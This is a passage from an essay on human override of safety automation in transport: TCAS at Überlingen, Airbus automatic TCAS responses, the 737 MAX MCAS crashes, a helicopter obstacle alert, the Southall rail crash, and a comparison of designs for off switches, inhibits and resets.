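A critic writing in FlightGlobal called compulsory obedience to TCAS misguided. He argued that regulators should require a manoeuvre only if it is known to work, and that TCAS might fail in some conflicts among three aircraft. In his view, the Tupolev's crew believed they were in such a conflict because the controller had reported traffic on the wrong side. But the controller made that mistake after the crew had chosen to descend, so it can't explain their first decision. EUROCONTROL also says that TCAS can handle several aircraft at once.

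The critic had a stronger argument about the software. TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew does the opposite of them, and he thought it hard to imagine a better occasion for doing so. But the version on board could do this only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together with less than 100 feet of vertical separation, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. The current version allows reversals in similar cases. The remedy for Überlingen therefore combined a stricter rule for pilots with software designed to allow for some pilots breaking it.

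### Autopilots that fly the advisory

Because many crews still respond weakly or not at all, Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot. When an advisory begins, the pilot can leave the autopilot on, and it flies the required climb or descent with a margin of 200 feet a minute. A pilot who prefers to fly by hand can follow guidance on the display. EUROCONTROL reports that about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had the function in use in September 2021. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wanted such systems to offer both options.

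This design still lets the pilot overrule TCAS, but if he does nothing and the autopilot is on, the aircraft follows the advisory. With ordinary TCAS, a startled pilot who freezes does not follow the advisory. The new function should help crews like the European ones who failed to respond to a "climb", but not a pilot who is determined to go the other way, as at Überlingen.

*SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, proposed extending automatic responses to all aircraft with the collision avoidance system TCAS, because pilots seldom respond to its instructions exactly as its design assumes. Airbus contributed to the document and sells the automatic function, so independent figures on the function's results would be useful.

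Another Airbus function prevents some resolution advisories, which gives pilots fewer chances to overrule one wrongly. Most of these advisories come in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, when TCAS can't detect that the aircraft is about to stop climbing or descending. After a traffic advisory, the function makes the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more slowly, so a resolution advisory is less likely.

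### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show what can happen when automation overrides pilots because of bad information. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Albright (2019), a pilot, explains that the model's larger engines made it unstable in some rare conditions. MCAS was meant to counter this by pushing the nose down when it was too high.

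MCAS took its information from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. Each aircraft carried a second sensor that could have exposed the error, but MCAS didn't compare the two.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training. It had also assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this assumption failed when MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew didn't understand what was happening or how to resolve it. According to The Independent, at high speed the pilots could not overcome the force pushing the nose down.

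The crews did have ways to overrule MCAS. Switches on the control column stopped it for a few seconds, after which it could act again. The Lion Air captain used them more than twenty times. A separate pair of switches cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. The Ethiopian crew used these, but then couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

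An earlier crew on the Lion Air aircraft had met the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* includes among the investigators' contributing factors that the aircraft's log didn't record that crew's use of the relevant checklist. The next crew therefore didn't learn of the one remedy that had worked.

The case for letting pilots overrule the automation is very strong here, since nobody could have survived by deferring to it. But the pilots already had that power and used it. Nobody had explained to them what they were fighting, and they had too little time to work it out. Albright worries that blaming Boeing will obscure the need for better pilot training. He has a point, but it is hard to train pilots to handle a function they haven't been told about.

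Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares readings from both sensors and lets MCAS act only once for each high-nose event. It also limits the force MCAS can apply so that pilots can always overcome it. The redesign increases pilots' authority mainly by restricting MCAS, which is sensible for a function that activates without a pilot's command.

### A correct alert and a dangerous response

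A warning can also cause harm when the equipment works. Before dawn on 22 October 2013, an air ambulance helicopter on its way to collect a patient crashed near Somerville, Tennessee, killing all three people on board. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, quoted in Aerossurance's *HTAWS Technology* (2015), the helicopter was climbing and turning right when tracking ended, at about 1,100 feet above the ground. An unlit 140-foot tower and a water tower stood nearby, and a broken layer of cloud began at 1,200 feet at an airport two miles away.

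The NTSB thought an obstacle alert had probably prompted the pilot to climb into cloud, where he lost control of the helicopter, which was not equipped for instrument flight. The evidence for the alert is thin, because investigators had no recording from the warning system and relied on research and test flights. They wrote in their analysis that the pilot "may have received" an alert, but treated it as a fact in their statement of probable cause.

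If the reconstruction is right, the system steered the pilot away from a tower without any information about the cloud above. A rule requiring an immediate climb would have increased the danger. Such a rule suits an airliner that can fly safely in cloud, but a helicopter pilot who must stay out of cloud may do better to slow down or turn. Designers and regulators therefore need to consider whether the required response is safe in the conditions where the alert is likely to sound.

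Aerossurance raises the wider concern that terrain warnings and night-vision goggles reduce the risk of many flights but also make it possible to attempt riskier ones. However, the operator, Hospital Wing, had turned down two calls that night because of the weather, and colleagues said the pilot strictly followed the rules.

### Southall, 1997: running with protection off

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed passenger train to London passed signals at caution and danger and hit a freight train at Southall, killing seven people. The train had two protective systems and neither was working. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) normally sounds a horn before a signal that isn't clear, and brakes the train if the driver doesn't acknowledge it. Staff had switched it off because of a fault. Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which can stop a train before it passes a red signal, was fitted but not switched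 on.

The driver had not really chosen to work without protection. According to an early report in The Independent, the AWS was logged as isolated when he took over at Cardiff, and normal procedure was to continue to the destination. The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed* reported that ATP was off because he had not been trained to use it. The official inquiry blamed his "unexplained inattention" first, but found that failures by the train company and the track owner contributed just as much.

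The BBC reported that a lawyer for the inquiry said there was "no doubt" that a working AWS would have prevented the crash. That is probably too confident. In October 1999, at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles away, the driver of another train acknowledged his AWS warnings but still passed a red signal, and 31 people died. AWS depends on the driver responding sensibly to its warnings, and ATP was designed for cases where that does not happen.

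Organisations can't simply ban all operation with faulty protection. A train that stops wherever its warning system fails strands its passengers and blocks the line. Aviation handles the same problem with a time limit. European guidance allows an airliner to fly for up to ten days with TCAS out of service, according to EUROCONTROL, and Germany allows three.

The risk of such a delay depends on how often the protection would have been needed. At the European rate of one resolution advisory every 7,000 hours, an airliner that flies 12 hours a day without TCAS has about a 1.7% chance of missing an advisory over ten days, and about 0.5% over three. A train driver meets signals at caution far more often, so running on to the next terminus without AWS exposes passengers to many more chances of error than flying for several days without TCAS.

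At Southall, operators could switch protection off, and leaving it off had become the organisation's habit. The inquiry heard that staff had noticed the AWS fault the night before and done nothing about it. A second person in the cab, a lower speed or a different train could each have reduced the risk, but somebody with authority had to insist on one before departure.

### Comparing the switches

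The choice isn't only between a switch and no switch. Designers can let an operator silence or cancel a system in several ways, each of which makes a different mistake more likely:

| Design | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent off switch | A faulty or useless system keeps distracting the operator or acting wrongly. | The operator forgets to restore it, or hands it on switched off. | Alaska's terrain inhibit switch; AWS isolation at Southall |
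| Inhibit that expires | The operator forgets to restore the system. | Alerts return at a bad moment, or the operator keeps pressing the button. | The pause button on many bedside monitors; the change the NTSB sought in A-18-15 |
| Override that leaves the system armed | One wrong activation does harm, or costs the operator all later protection. | A system with a failed sensor acts again and again. | The Auto GCAS cancel switch; the column switches on the 737 MAX |
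| Reset at each start | An old decision carries over to a new journey. | The operator switches the system off by routine and has no protection for the whole journey. | European speed assistance |
| No switch | A mistaken operator defeats the protection. | Nobody can stop a system that is wrong. | Speed limiters in heavy lorries |

The European rules on speed assistance combine two of these designs, an override and a reset. The European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains that in versions that cut engine power, the driver overrides the limit by pressing harder on the accelerator. Volvo Cars' *Intelligent Speed Assist (ISA)* describes a reset on two Volvo models, in which the system comes back on when a new drive begins.

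ETSC's *Briefing* recommends that an override should also end by itself. A driver overtaking a lorry could press the accelerator hard to finish the manoeuvre. She would hear a warning if she stayed above the limit for several seconds, and normal assistance would resume once she slowed down. She wouldn't have to remember to turn it back on, whereas the Hageland pilots had to remember to turn off their inhibit switch.

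A reset also makes disabling the system slightly tiresome, since a driver who makes three trips a day has to switch it off about 1,100 times a year. That should discourage someone who mildly dislikes the system, but not someone who regularly speeds. Autocar mentions Swedish and Dutch research in which drivers went more slowly with speed assistance even when they could switch it off, so optional protection can still help. But in the British trials by Lai and Carsten, the drivers who most needed the system overrode it most.

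Resets work less well in aircraft, because the danger often arises later in the same flight. Some Airbus models solve a similar problem by changing the level of protection with the phase of flight. On the A350 and A380, TCAS gives only traffic advisories on the ground, then switches to full protection automatically as the aircraft climbs through 1,000 feet. That should prevent the mistake that apparently left some European crews without resolution advisories.

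For protection that acts on its own, an override that leaves the system armed seems the best starting point, because most wrong activations are brief. But the 737 MAX accidents show that this isn't enough when a sensor has failed. Operators then also need a control that disables the function completely, a clear sign that it is off, and someone responsible for getting the fault repaired. For systems that only warn, an inhibit that expires would usually be better than one that doesn't, provided it lasts for a suitable time for the work.

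Removing the switch makes most sense when the system can do little harm. The European Commission notes that lorry speed limiters cap only the maximum speed. A properly working limiter can't make a lorry brake or steer, so the driver loses little by being unable to switch it off.

### Training, monitoring and procedures

Better training might let operators keep their off switches and use them well. *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, attributes several early problems with collision avoidance to deficient crew training. That diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't show how much training helps.

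Differences in training can't fully explain why the two crews at Überlingen responded differently to their TCAS advisories, because only the Tupolev's crew had a controller telling them to do the opposite. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator and began to respond within about two seconds. The Tupolev's pilots had completed a course and practised in a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator, and as far as their company knew they had never received a real advisory. The BFU considered the lack of simulator practice a disadvantage.

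Teamwork training helped even less. Airlines use a programme called crew resource management to teach crews to question one another. The instructor who dismissed the co-pilot's doubts was qualified to teach it. The co-pilot had not taken the course, and the BFU thought him too unassertive to make the instructor reconsider. The case shows that a person can know the principles and still not apply them with half a minute left, though a single case can't show that such training fails.

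Airlines can use flight-data monitoring to find out what crews do. EUROCONTROL and IATA have published guidance on assessing responses to resolution advisories, and an online tool grades each response. An airline that finds its pilots respond late can retrain them before anyone gets hurt. It is still unclear whether this improves later responses, because neither organisation's guidance includes a comparison of airlines before and after they adopted it.

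Procedures can prevent some conflicts between people and machines, so that neither has to be overruled. EUROCONTROL recommends that a controller who sees two aircraft dangerously close, and has no report of a TCAS advisory, tell them to turn rather than climb or descend. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, so an instruction to turn can't directly contradict it. If the Zurich controller had told the Tupolev to turn, its crew could have followed TCAS without feeling that they were disobeying him.

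Some countries also send advisories automatically to the controller's screen, as the BFU recommended. The message can take several seconds to arrive. At Überlingen, the controller gave the first instruction to descend before the advisory, so the message could not have prevented it. The second instruction came seven seconds after the advisory, and the message might not have arrived by then.

The evidence that a written rule changes behaviour is mixed. In the European radar study, at least about 15 years after ICAO's amendment, crews still responded poorly to many advisories, but hardly any made the most dangerous error, which is to move in the opposite direction to the one advised. There are no comparable figures from before the rule, so the rule may have nearly eliminated that error, or the error may always have been rare.

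A better test is already possible because Airbus has built its automatic TCAS response into every new A320-family aircraft since February 2017, and many airlines fly older and newer ones on the same routes with the same pilots. Comparing responses between the two groups would show how much the automatic function adds to training and rules. Researchers would need to check that the function was switched on and count separately the advisories that pilots flew by hand. They should also record every time a pilot overruled the autopilot and work out afterwards whether the pilot was right.
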